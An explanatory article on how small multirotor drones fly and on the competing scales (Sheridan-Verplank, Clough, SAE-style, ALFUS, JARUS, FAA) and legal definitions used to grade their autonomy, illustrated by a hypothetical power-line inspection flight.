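# Autonomy levels in small drones: from remote piloting to fully autonomous flight

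## How a small drone flies and what its pilot does

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, is an aircraft with nobody aboard. Under US rules, a small drone weighs less than 55 lb (25 kg). Small drones range from models that a person steers by hand to machines that take off, find their way around obstacles and land with nobody at the controls. *Types of drone the Regulation refers to*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives the EU's legal definition of a drone as an aircraft with no pilot on board that either flies autonomously or is flown by a pilot from elsewhere. An autonomy level is a grade for how much of a task the machine does and how much a person does. These grades are easier to understand with some knowledge of what flying involves, because a good part of the work on a small drone happens too fast for anyone to do by hand.

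### The parts

Most small drones are multirotors, which use several propellers for lift and can hover. Most have four propellers and are called quadcopters or quadrotors. *Quadrotor Experimental Dynamic Identification with Comprehensive NARX Neural Networks* (2023) lists the parts of a 1.05 kg research quadrotor. Four electric motors turn ten-inch propellers, and each motor has an electronic speed controller that regulates its current. An 11.1-volt, 4,500 milliamp-hour lithium battery (about 50 watt-hours) supplies the power. One chip holds three gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and three accelerometers; together these are the inertial sensors. A barometer gives height from air pressure, and a 2.4 GHz radio receives the pilot's commands. A 72 MHz microcontroller, much slower than a phone's processor, does the calculations. A drone's autopilot consists of its onboard computer and the software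 that stabilises the aircraft and follows commands or a route.

According to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, this open-source autopilot needs at least a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer, and every automatic mode also needs a source of global position, normally a satellite navigation receiver such as GPS. A camera is payload, though it can also serve as a sensor. Software that interprets its images often runs on a separate companion computer, which sends commands to the autopilot. The drone may also have two radios, one carrying the pilot's stick movements with little delay and another exchanging data with a ground station, the laptop or tablet on which an operator plans and monitors the flight.

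### Why it cannot stay upright alone

The propeller blades have a fixed angle, so the autopilot can vary only how fast each propeller spins. *A robust but easily implementable remote control for quadrotors* (2020) explains that, to roll right, the autopilot speeds up the motor on one side and slows the one opposite. Pitching forward works the same way with the front and rear motors. Two propellers spin clockwise and two counterclockwise. When the autopilot speeds up the clockwise pair and slows the others, the body turns counterclockwise on the spot (yaws) in reaction.

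To travel horizontally, the whole aircraft has to lean so that part of its thrust points sideways. *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors* (Grob and Bresciani, 2020) gives the example of a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which takes a lean of about 22 degrees. An unwanted lean also accelerates the aircraft, and ten degrees for one second leaves it sliding at about 1.7 metres per second.

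And unwanted leans grow. Gravity pulls through the centre of mass and the thrust tilts along with the body, so a tilted quadcopter feels no twist back towards level. Pounds, Mahony and Corke (2010), in *Modelling and Control of a Large Quadrotor Robot*, put this mathematically for a craft near hover with no control inputs. Its pitching obeys an equation of the form

s³ + Bs² + Cs + D = 0

Each solution s describes how one component of a small disturbance develops. The component dies away if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive. C equals the sum of the solutions multiplied in pairs, so all three components can die away only if C is greater than zero. In the model, C is zero whatever the craft's shape. The craft swings wider and wider if its centre of gravity is below the rotors, even though this pendulum-like arrangement is the intuitive fix. If the centre of gravity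 is above the rotors, the craft topples, and if it is level with them, a disturbance neither grows nor corrects itself.

Their own 4 kg machine had its centre of gravity a few millimetres above the rotors, and the growth rate of its tilt was 2.578 per second. At that rate a tilt doubles roughly every 0.27 seconds, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds given their error margins, and one degree would become thirty in under a second and a half. Motor response matters just as much. The motors and rotors alone took 0.2 seconds to change speed, which made the vehicle uncontrollable. Flight became possible only with a faster speed controller that cut this to 0.05 seconds. With the autopilot correcting 50 times a second, the machine then flew outdoors for 25 seconds and held its tilt within one degree of level for five of them. A pilot worked the throttle while the autopilot did all the balancing, a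 division of labour that every later multirotor has kept.

Even a very good pilot could not balance a multirotor by controlling its motors directly, according to RoboticLab's *UAV Building Components*. People did fly early hobby quadcopters without automatic levelling, but Pounds and colleagues note that even those used gyroscopes to damp the rotation. Current autopilots make far more than 50 corrections a second. The 1.05 kg research machine recalculates 250 times a second, and PX4's innermost loop runs 800 times a second by default. Drones under 50 grams, which have little mass to resist a gust, typically need about 500 corrections a second, according to Zango and Lan (2026) in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*.

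### Flight modes, from sticks to replanning

The software makes its corrections in nested loops. The outermost loop compares the aircraft's position with its target and calculates a velocity and an acceleration. The loops inside it convert the acceleration into a tilt and the tilt error into a rate of rotation, and the innermost loop converts the error in that rate into motor speeds. All of them depend on state estimation, the running calculation of position, speed and attitude (which way the aircraft is tilted and facing) from imperfect sensors. A flight mode mainly determines which loop receives the pilot's commands. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show that some modes bypass the position loop entirely. The multirotor version of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has 25 modes, of which ten are in regular use according to ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*, but five kinds cover the range.

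In Acro mode, the sticks set how fast the aircraft rotates. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* explains that when the pilot lets go, the rotation stops but the aircraft stays at whatever angle it had reached, even upside down. The pilot decides tilt, height, speed and route from moment to moment, and the computer only makes the rotation match the sticks. Racing and acrobatic pilots want this control. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes Betaflight, the software many of them use, as leaving the pilot largely responsible for stability.

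With self-levelling, the stick sets the aircraft's tilt angle, and the aircraft levels itself when the pilot releases the stick. It still coasts on its momentum, drifts with the wind and gains or loses height, so the pilot has to control position and altitude. A variant called Altitude mode also holds the height. Neither mode needs satellite navigation, so both are natural fallbacks when the aircraft loses its position fix.

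Position hold makes a drone much easier to fly. The sticks work somewhat like a car's accelerator, and when the pilot releases them, the drone brakes to a stop and stays at that point in the air, even in wind. This gives a beginner time to think. The pilot still chooses where to go and how fast, and still has to avoid obstacles such as trees, because position hold does not prevent collisions.

With a pre-planned route, which PX4 calls Mission mode, people make most of the decisions before take-off. Someone draws the waypoints on a map, sets heights and speeds, and uploads the plan, which the autopilot then flies with no stick input. In Return mode, the drone climbs to a set altitude, flies home and lands. During the flight, the operator decides only whether to let the drone continue. The plan depends on the accuracy of the map, which won't show new obstacles such as a crane put up the day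 before.

A drone that replans its route around what it senses is meant to handle obstacles such as a crane. In the map-based version that Zango and Lan describe, the software marks sensed obstacles on a grid, searches the grid for a clear path to the goal, smooths the corners so the aircraft can fly them, and revises the path as new measurements arrive. One 27-gram research drone uses four single-point laser rangefinders and no map. When it meets an obstacle, it follows the edge until the direct line to its goal is clear. This takes almost no memory, but without extra logic to detect loops, the drone can circle indefinitely in a complicated space. With either method, a person still chooses the goal and the limits, such as the area, minimum height and clearance from obstacles, and decides whether the flight should happen at all.

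The stabilising loops are the same in all five. Replanning software sends them targets much as a pilot's sticks would. Even a drone with excellent obstacle avoidance falls if the innermost loop fails.

### Automatic, autonomous, and the loop

Remote piloting means that a person commands the aircraft's motion from elsewhere during the flight. It is usually called teleoperation when the pilot relies on the aircraft's own camera and sensors instead of seeing it directly. Elmokadem (2021), in *Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs*, observed that many drone applications still relied on manual flight or teleoperation because of doubts about the reliability of more autonomous flight.

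An automatic drone follows preset steps, while an autonomous one chooses its actions in flight based on what it senses. Flying a waypoint mission is therefore automatic, and replanning the route to avoid a crane is autonomous.

Usage is much looser than this. PX4 classes its Mission mode, and even Land, as "autonomous", meaning only that they need no stick input. EASA, in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), would call a waypoint flight automatic, because a remote pilot must be ready to take control if something happens that the program does not cover. EASA reserves "autonomous" for drones that can handle unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. *Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) also has an autonomous category, but allows human intervention in emergencies that require it. A drone that replans its own path but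 needs a pilot to take over when a motor fails is therefore autonomous under the survey's definition but not under EASA's. Some laws define the term more narrowly still, as flight in which no pilot can intervene.

A separate set of terms describes the person's role. A human in the loop acts on each decision, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. According to Wang and colleagues, a drone with a human in the loop depends heavily on its radio link to the ground, while one with a human on the loop can manage for a while without it. The two sets of terms should be kept apart because the person's role can change while the software stays the same. In a waypoint mission, for example, the operator is on the loop while watching the screen and out of the loop after they stop watching.

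A function's operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the places, weather, traffic and other circumstances in which it was designed to work. Autopilots check some of these conditions themselves. PX4, for example, will not switch into a mode that needs a position fix until it has one. On most small drones, the operator has to check others, such as whether there is fog at the far end of the route. Beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight is flight where the operator cannot see the aircraft directly. The US small-drone rules of 2016 kept the old principle that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft, and so required the remote pilot to keep the drone in view. The US regulator, the FAA, has allowed exceptions through waivers and similar permissions, including for infrastructure inspection, according to its *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025).

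### A flight to a tower

Take a quadcopter of 1 kg whose operator sends it 3 km to photograph a power-line tower and bring the pictures home. If the aircraft is half a metre across, then at that distance it spans about half an arcminute, roughly half of what a good eye can resolve. The flight is BVLOS for most of its length, and anything the operator knows about it comes through the radio. It needs seven functions:

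- Stabilise. The tilt has to stay under control, many times a second, including in the gusts around the tower.
- Navigate: work out where the aircraft is and follow the way out, around the tower and back.
- Avoid obstacles. Here these include the very thing the drone has come to photograph, along with its wires, which are thin and hard to see.
- Avoid aircraft, for example a helicopter inspecting the same line. Within sight of the pilot this is a job for the pilot's eyes. PX4 can react to the signals of aircraft that carry a transponder, which is no help with those that don't.
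- Manage energy. At 10 metres per second the round trip takes ten minutes plus the time at the tower. Add a wind of 5 metres per second blowing from home towards the tower and the outward leg shrinks to three minutes and twenty seconds, while the return grows to ten minutes. A battery that looks healthy on arrival may not be enough.
- Handle faults, such as a lost position fix, a failing sensor or a silent radio. PX4 lets the operator choose responses beforehand (land, hold position, return), but only for whichever fault comes first; after that, built-in code takes over.
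- Decide to abort. Nothing need be broken for this. Somebody may be standing under the tower, or the light may have gone and the pictures would be useless.

Drones have long stabilised themselves, and on a flight like this one nobody would want to do it by hand. The FAA's document makes the operator responsible for checking that the drone is ready, monitoring its performance and staying aware of hazards and changes in the weather, which is demanding for someone 3 km away looking at a tablet. It is less settled which of the seven functions the operator can hand to the machine, under what conditions, and who is responsible for the result.

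## Scales that give the whole aircraft one level

Some scales describe how much of a flight the machine handles by giving the whole aircraft one level, from full human control at the bottom to full machine control at the top. Engineers have been building such scales since at least 1978. The scales measure different things, so the same drone on the same flight can be level 2 on one and level 4 on another.

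### Who makes the decision

The most famous ladder comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they distinguished ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, list all ten, which amount to this:

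1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists possible actions and the person picks one.
3. The computer cuts the list down to a few.
4. The computer recommends a single action.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
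9. The computer acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person.

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the human learns of an action only afterwards, if at all. The aviation safety site SKYbrary uses a version of this list to argue that pilots and air traffic controllers face a choice among levels rather than a choice between being in the loop or out of it.

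On the flight to the power-line tower, the battery is running down while the drone takes photographs, and the flight home into the wind will take ten minutes. At level 2, the operator's tablet shows three options: carry on, fly home or land on the spot. At level 5, it shows a proposal to fly home and a button to approve it. At level 6, a countdown starts, and the drone flies home unless the operator cancels in time. At level 7, the drone turns round and a message appears. The computer compares the energy left with the energy needed in the same way at all four levels, which differ only in how much say the operator has.

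A high level does not imply a hard task. A household thermostat turns on the boiler without notifying anyone, which puts it at level 8 or above. Software that spots a hairline crack in an insulator and recommends a second look performs a far more difficult task, but it is at level 4. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports, so an operator who turns off a pop-up message could move a drone from 7 to 8 without changing how it flies.

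Sheridan's ten levels also describe one decision at a time. Flying a drone involves many decisions, and a person may make some and leave others to the drone. Giving the whole aircraft one level therefore means choosing one decision to represent the rest.

### What the aircraft can cope with

Bruce Clough, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted a scale to measure research progress towards the Pentagon's goal of uncrewed aircraft that could replace piloted ones on any conceivable mission. The scale had to be simple enough for senior managers to grasp from a couple of slides, but fine enough to show what each research programme had achieved. Clough's paper on the problem, "Metrics, Schmetrics!", appeared in *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002), a volume of workshop papers from NIST, the US standards institute.

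Clough insisted on measuring autonomy rather than intelligence because the Air Force needed to know how well an aircraft would do its job without human help, which an intelligence test would not show. He defined intelligence as the ability to discover knowledge and use it, and autonomy as the ability to generate one's own purposes without outside instruction. Bacteria, for example, are quite autonomous without being intelligent, while his three-year-old daughter was very smart but mostly not autonomous.

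In a month of searching, he found only two existing measures. The first, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, let him plot an ant, a human and a toaster on the same chart, but it would have given a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one the same score if they flew the same mission. On the second, from Draper Laboratory, a fairly simple group of drones already reached the maximum. He missed Sheridan's levels because, he explained in a note, he had searched for "autonomy" instead of "teleoperation".

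His team wrote its own chart and then rewrote it when an engineer pointed out that the software would be replacing pilots, so they might as well assess it like one. The final version describes how the aircraft observes, orients itself, decides and acts:

- **Level 0:** a remote pilot flies the aircraft.
- **Levels 1 and 2:** the aircraft follows a plan that people wrote before take-off. At level 2 it also monitors its own health and can switch to another stored plan.
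- **Levels 3 and 4:** at level 3 it works out how serious a fault is, adjusts its controls to compensate for most failures, and breaks off the mission if that isn't enough. At level 4 it replans its own path when something happens.
- **Levels 5 and 6:** it works in a group. People give the group a detailed plan at level 5 and only a goal at level 6.
- **Levels 7 to 9:** it reads the enemy, estimating a trajectory at level 7, tactics at level 8 and strategy at level 9. Clough's example of an order at level 8 is "go SCUD hunting", after the mobile missile.
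- **Level 10:** it is capable of total independence.

Later writers disagree about how many levels Clough's scale has. Atyabi and colleagues give nine, and *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020) gives the same number in nearly the same words. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) gives 11, which is correct, since both versions of the chart have rows numbered 0 to 10. Clough may have started the confusion, because his text mentions ten levels and puts the remotely piloted aircraft at level 1, but his charts put it at level 0.

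The lower levels describe how one aircraft handles faults and unexpected events, while most of the upper levels describe military teamwork. This change of subject matters more than the number of levels. As *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* points out, this order implies that an aircraft must reach level 4 or 5 on its own before it can join a group. That seems wrong for drones in a light show, which can fly in formation by following fixed routes. A drone that inspects towers alone has little to gain above level 4, however capable it becomes.

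Clough reported that the chart worked well for its purpose, planning budgets. Twenty years later, the Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from an air-power think tank, argued that the Air Force needed a new framework, because the Pentagon's drone categories left out autonomy, and NIST's ALFUS framework covered unmanned systems of all kinds without specifically addressing aircraft. New scales keep appearing, including one for swarms that Garagić and Wolff proposed in *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence* on behalf of their company, Palladyne AI.

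### Borrowing the levels for cars

The engineering society SAE International publishes a scale for self-driving cars that runs from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2 a person does at least part of the driving and supervises the rest. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when alerted. At level 4 the car can also handle its own failures under those conditions, and at level 5 it can do both under any conditions.

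Several writers have adapted this for drones. Radovic (2019) wrote *The 5 Levels of Drone Autonomy* for the market research firm Drone Industry Insights. Racing drones are at level 0, and ordinary camera drones, which use satellite positioning to steady themselves, are at level 1. A drone that flies an uploaded survey route is at level 2. At level 3 it also detects a treetop in its path, stops and alerts the pilot, who steers it clear. Level 3+ is for drones that are kept in a box on site and work unsupervised, for example surveying a mine twice a week. At level 4 a drone finds its own way around obstacles, as camera drones that follow a person do. Radovic knew of no drone at level 5.

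*The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy* (Kumar, Derenick and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper from the drone company Exyn Technologies, uses a scale closer to the one for cars. Its levels depend on who does the flying and who provides the "fallback", meaning the response when the system fails or the drone leaves its operating conditions. At level 3 the software does all the flying, but the operator provides the fallback, so the software must warn them in time to take over. At level 4 the drone can provide the fallback itself, and it may delay an operator's request to disengage the software.

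Level 4 has three sublevels because it covers so much. A 4A drone flies around obstacles. A 4B drone can also tell that an apparent obstacle is only dust and fly through it. A 4C drone uses what it sees to change its mission, for instance by breaking off a search to bring medical help to an injured survivor.

These two scales differ even though they derive from the same earlier scale. A drone that flies an uploaded route and leaves it to avoid obstacles can be level 4 on Radovic's scale and level 3 on Kumar and colleagues'. Radovic's level 3 also requires the pilot to pay attention throughout, while the Exyn version only requires the pilot to be ready to respond to a request.

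Fallback is the most useful idea to carry over from cars, because the manufacturer has to name the person or program responsible when things go wrong, and the conditions under which that holds. Much of the rest fits drones badly. Radovic's level 1, for example, excludes controlling speed and direction at the same time, which makes sense for a car with cruise control. But a drone holding its position in wind controls both at once, and Radovic still puts drones steadied by satellite positioning at level 1. Level 0 is called "no automation", but even a racing quadcopter needs a computer to control its rotation.

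Another difference, Kumar and colleagues point out, is that a self-driving car can rely on a largely known and mappable road network, while a drone may fly down a mine, between buildings or beside an electricity tower.

A car in trouble can often pull over and stay stopped without using energy, but a drone that stops in midair has to hover. Hovering drains the battery and depends on the motors, sensors and stabilising software, any of which may have failed. Kumar and colleagues call the safest available state the "minimal risk condition". In their example, a drone that meets a dangerous gust moves to a safe place to hover, finishes the job if it can, or returns to a safe landing zone. The drone has to keep flying in the dangerous wind to do any of these.

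A level 3 car has a driver on board who can look through the windscreen and take the controls, but a drone's pilot relies on a radio link for the request for help, the pictures needed to understand the problem, and the commands to fix it. If the link fails along with something else, the drone has no fallback. A level 3 drone is therefore unsafe beyond radio range unless it has some level 4 abilities.

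With no passengers to protect, a drone can ditch in an empty field to avoid hurting anyone, even if that wrecks it. Kumar and colleagues include sacrificing the aircraft in this way among their requirements for true autonomy.

### One flight, four grades

Suppose the operator uploads the route to the tower and watches on a tablet. The drone steers around obstacles and reports each detour. When the battery runs low, it flies home unless the operator cancels, and if it loses the radio link, it returns by itself. It has no backup systems and cannot compensate for a failed motor, and the operator must be ready to take over if anything else goes wrong.

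| Scale | What raises the level | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The person has less say in a decision | 1, 6 and 7 | The operator chooses the route (1), can cancel the low-battery return (6) and learns of detours afterwards (7) |
| Clough | The aircraft copes with more faults and events, then with teammates and enemies | 2, or 4 for its best feature | It can switch to a stored plan (2) and replan its path (4), but lacks the fault handling of level 3 |
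| Radovic | The pilot does less and the drone handles obstacles better | 4 for what it does, 3 for what the pilot must do | It flies around obstacles, but has no backups and needs an attentive pilot |
| Kumar and colleagues | The software takes over the flying, then the fallback | 3 | It does all the flying, but the operator must deal with failures it cannot handle |

A small change can matter on one scale but not on another. Without its obstacle sensors, the drone drops to level 2 on Radovic's scale, but its low-battery return stays at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's. If the operator goes home and leaves the drone to fly from a box, its grade on Clough's scale stays the same because the aircraft's abilities have not changed. The same flight would no longer be acceptable on the Exyn scale, because level 3 requires someone ready to take over.

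Atyabi and colleagues applied the Draper measure to three imaginary underwater vehicles, one fully autonomous, one partly autonomous and one under full human control. All three got the same result because the measure counts what a vehicle can do, wherever the ability comes from. A vehicle with a good communications link and a skilled operator therefore gets the same result as one that needs neither. They concluded that none of the three measures they tried, including Clough's, adequately showed the differences between the vehicles.

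People want levels mainly to draw conclusions from them. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* gives as reasons for grading that an owner might expect a particular performance from a given level and that different regulations might apply to different levels. The tower drone needs someone watching it, but a buyer who reads "level 4" on a brochure could easily conclude that it doesn't. The buyer might also assume that it will avoid the wires, although a drone can earn the grade by dodging trees while following a cyclist. Kumar and colleagues warn that a drone can appear highly autonomous in surroundings that suit its sensors, which leaves room for false claims from what they call "a dubious setup".

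A buyer can't tell from a drone's level how often it succeeds. For level 5, Kumar and colleagues require repeated successful flights in any environment, but they don't say how many flights or what failure rate would be acceptable. The steps between levels are also unequal. Clough drew the gaps on his early charts as growing exponentially to show how much harder each step was than the one before, so a drone at level 4 is less than halfway to level 8.

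Engineers have known about these problems since at least about 2003, when participants at a NIST workshop heard that managers liked to have one number, as in "my vehicle is a 5", and that developers resisted reducing their work to one. ALFUS combines several measures, and JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, grades functions individually. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, calls the whole idea of autonomy levels unsound.

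A regulator would be wrong to treat the level as a measure of danger. The 27-gram research drone finds its own way around obstacles, like a level 4 aircraft on Radovic's scale, while a 24 kg crop sprayer following an uploaded route is at level 2. If higher levels required more safety checks, the research drone would need more than the sprayer, which is nearly 900 times as heavy.

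## Grading each function separately, and the dispute over levels

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the ten levels of Sheridan's own scale mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out, although a machine can also take over the work that comes before the choice. They divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and graded the automation of each stage separately, from low to high.

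Inspecting the power-line tower for damage is a task of this kind. The drone takes the pictures, software marks possible cracks, an engineer decides which ones matter, and a crew climbs up with tools. Automation is high in the first two stages and close to zero in the last two. A single number would hide both this difference and the weak point in the process. If the engineer looks only at the marked pictures, no human will see a crack that the software misses, even though the decision stage is under human control.

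### Three scores instead of one

NIST's ALFUS project, which began in 2003, graded the mission and the surroundings as well as the machine. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, illustrate the reason with a washing machine, which runs a wash cycle without human help but hardly counts as highly autonomous. They score an unmanned system on three axes. Human independence is the share of sensing, planning, deciding and acting that the machine does for itself. Mission complexity rises with factors such as tight time limits, the precision required and the need to work with others. Environmental complexity rises with bad weather, poor light and obstacles such as power lines, and falls where satellite positioning makes navigation easier.

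The group originally called the combined result a level of autonomy. But people usually take that phrase to mean independence from humans, and by that measure an ant and a military robot could both get the top score. So the group kept "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis and renamed the three-axis result "contextual autonomous capability". The new name is meant to show that the result applies to a particular mission in a particular place, so a drone's score over open farmland doesn't carry over to flying beside a tower.

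NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), the project's volume of definitions, also names four operating modes:

- Remote control: the operator controls the machine continuously while looking straight at it, and the machine takes no initiative.
- Teleoperation: the operator relies on the machine's sensors, and either steers it or feeds it one small goal after another.
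- Semi-autonomous: the human, the machine or both plan and conduct the mission, and the machine runs itself between human inputs.
- Fully autonomous: the machine completes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention and while adapting to changing conditions.

A drone's operating mode can change within minutes. The operator might take off manually (remote control), let the drone fly the route (semi-autonomous), and then use the camera to edge it closer to an insulator (teleoperation).

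Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had left much unsolved, including overlap between the axes. A wire near the flight path makes the surroundings more difficult and also makes it harder to photograph something next to the wire, so it can raise the scores for both the surroundings and the task. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate.

Then there is the arithmetic. To score a mission, an assessor breaks it into small tasks, scores each task on many separate measures, and combines the results using weights. In one worked example, a task scores 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2, and the result is

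(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The formula divides by the number of scores, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the same weights, the formula would turn two perfect scores of 10 into an 11. The authors asked whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and they allowed only weights of 0 and 1 for the measures until someone worked out proper guidelines.

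Even a correct average can mislead, because a machine with poor perception cannot carry out sophisticated behaviour that depends on it. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest taking the lower of the two scores when this happens. They also doubt whether anyone could grade a whole machine by averaging over its missions, since this might mean breaking down every mission in every environment.

Human independence is also hard to measure. The paper's summary table puts a machine near the bottom of the scale if a human interacts with it 66 to 95% of the time, and at about level 7 if the figure is 6 to 35%. Suppose the tower flight lasts 12 minutes and the operator spends 20 seconds of it giving commands. That is under 3% of the flight, which belongs near the top of the scale. But the paper also lists monitoring as a possible part of interaction time, and an operator who watches the tablet throughout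 is interacting for 100% of the flight, so the same flight could be placed at either end of the axis.

Finally, the group asked whether a machine that scores 5 on all three axes is comparable to one that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence, or to one that scores 7, 2 and 6 on the same axes. All three add up to 15. They are surely not comparable for someone who inspects towers, because the last machine can operate only in easy surroundings. The group generally thought that a single number oversimplified the matter.

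### One level for one function

JARUS, the group of national aviation authorities, went for something much simpler. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, set out a way to assess automation function by function. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of the method, describes six levels and shows how each would apply to the control of airspeed:

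- Level 0, manual operation. The pilot works the throttle and has no airspeed reading.
- Level 1, assisted operation. A display gives the airspeed and its limits, and the pilot adjusts the throttle.
- Level 2, task reduction. The pilot sets a speed and the machine works the throttle to hold it.
- Level 3, supervised automation. The machine sets the speed too, while the pilot watches continuously and can step in.
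- Level 4, manage by exception. The machine alerts the pilot if the speed goes beyond preset limits. The pilot need not watch but must be available.
- Level 5, full automation. Nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene at any stage.

From level 3 upwards, the machine does much the same work, but the pilot's duty changes. To move from level 3 to level 4, a manufacturer needs an alert that goes off whenever it should, and good enough evidence that the pilot can stop watching. It may not need a better way of choosing speeds.

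Each level applies only within stated operating conditions. With the same software, speed control might be at level 4 in light wind and level 2 in gusts.

One difficulty with the method is that the assessor must decide where one function ends and the next begins. At level 2, the machine fully controls the throttle and the pilot fully controls the target speed. If the assessor treats these as two functions, one is highly automated and the other is manual, so neither gets the intermediate grade. EU Drone Port gives the example of a drone that follows a person. Sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles can each have a different level, and the follow-me mode as a whole can have yet another.

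### Seven grades for the tower flight

Take the same tower drone as before, with its obstacle avoidance and its automatic returns, and suppose that the tablet also displays nearby aircraft that carry a transponder. A reasonable set of JARUS grades would be these:

| Function | Level | Conditions | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | 5 | Moderate wind, all motors working | Nothing |
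| Navigate | 3 | Good position fix, accurate map | Watch the track and stop the drone if it strays |
| Avoid obstacles | 3 on the way, 1 near the wires | Daylight; on the way, obstacles the sensors can pick up | Watch the detours, then steer by camera near the wires |
| Avoid aircraft | 1 | The other aircraft has a working transponder | Read the display and move the drone |
| Manage energy | 4 | Wind close to the forecast | Stay available and respond to the alert |
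| Handle faults | 5 for a lost link, 2 for a lost position fix | One fault at a time | Nothing for the link; fly by hand without the fix |
| Decide to abort | 1 | Working camera and radio link | Look at the pictures and decide |

The operator has to keep the drone away from aircraft and spot anyone standing under the tower. The lowest grades reflect this workload much better than the average, which is 3.1 if the higher grade is used where there are two, and which would suggest that the operator merely supervises. Huang and colleagues preferred the lower score to the mean for the same reason when one ability depends on another.

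The scale also has no number for a function that nobody performs, which is the most dangerous entry an assessor could find in the table. A helicopter without a transponder won't appear on the tablet, and the operator, 3 km away, may not see it either. Calling this level 0 would be wrong, because level 0 means that a human performs the function by hand.

The rows are not independent either. If the drone loses its position fix, it can neither follow its route nor return automatically. The operator, who had been watching a screen, must now fly it by hand using the camera while it drifts with the wind. If the radio link then fails too, the level 5 return meant to handle a lost link is unavailable.

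JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) similarly allows levels for a group of functions, but warns that they can oversimplify and that automation really happens in individual functions. It also suggests that some functions, such as responsibility for the safety of the operation, may never become fully autonomous.

The newest of these schemes drops the numbers. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers aircraft of every kind, drones included, and starts from the principle that designers automate tasks rather than aircraft. It sorts automation into four categories by asking whether the machine can perform the task, whether the pilot must monitor it, and whether the pilot can perform the task instead:

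- Assistive automation helps the pilot but cannot do the task alone, like the tower drone's traffic display.
- Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and stands ready to take over. The drone's route-following belongs here.
- Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and outside them the pilot does the task. Battery management comes close to this.
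- Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must behave appropriately in all possible operating conditions.

That last requirement is stricter than JARUS's level 5, which a designer can reach by narrowing the operating conditions. Stabilisation on an ordinary quadcopter illustrates the difference. No pilot can take over the motors, so stabilisation can only belong in the FAA's autonomous category. But the drone falls if a motor fails, so if motor failure counts as a possible operating condition, stabilisation doesn't meet that category's requirement.

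### When the law calls a drone autonomous

Lawyers have mostly asked instead whether a pilot can intervene. *Autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, takes its definition from a 2011 circular by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Under that definition, a drone is autonomous if it "does not allow pilot intervention" in how the flight is managed. ICAO's manual on remotely piloted aircraft has the same definition, and a draft ICAO working paper (2017) quotes it alongside a second one. The manual defines an autonomous operation as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft operates without pilot intervention.

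JARUS (2017) repeats both definitions in a glossary for people applying for permission to fly. It notes that the definitions reflect the views of most of its working group, not a consensus among authorities. EU Regulation 2019/947, the main EU law on flying drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene.

These definitions have odd results. A quadcopter that follows an uploaded route and has no radio receiver is autonomous under ICAO's definition because nobody can intervene, even though it would fly into a crane parked in its path. A drone that can replan its route, avoid the crane, cope with a failed motor and choose its own landing site is not autonomous under that definition if its operator has a working stop button, even if the operator never uses it.

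Definitions based on ability reverse the result. *Autonomous Operations Basics* quotes one from ASTM International, a standards body, which requires the ability and the authority to work out a new course of action without a predefined plan. Under that definition, the expensive drone could qualify but the cheap one could not. The cheap drone doesn't adapt to anything, so NIST's fully autonomous mode also excludes it. So does EASA's explanation for the public, which describes an autonomous drone as able to handle unforeseen emergencies. EASA's explanation and the EU regulation can therefore lead to different classifications of the same aircraft.

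Other people use "autonomous" for flights that have a pilot in charge. A National Academies publication calls a preprogrammed flight "completely autonomous" but stresses that the remote pilot must be able to take direct command. AVweb's *Fully Autonomous Drone Operation Approved* reports that American Robotics could fly drones without anyone on site, though each drone still had its own remote pilot, possibly thousands of miles away.

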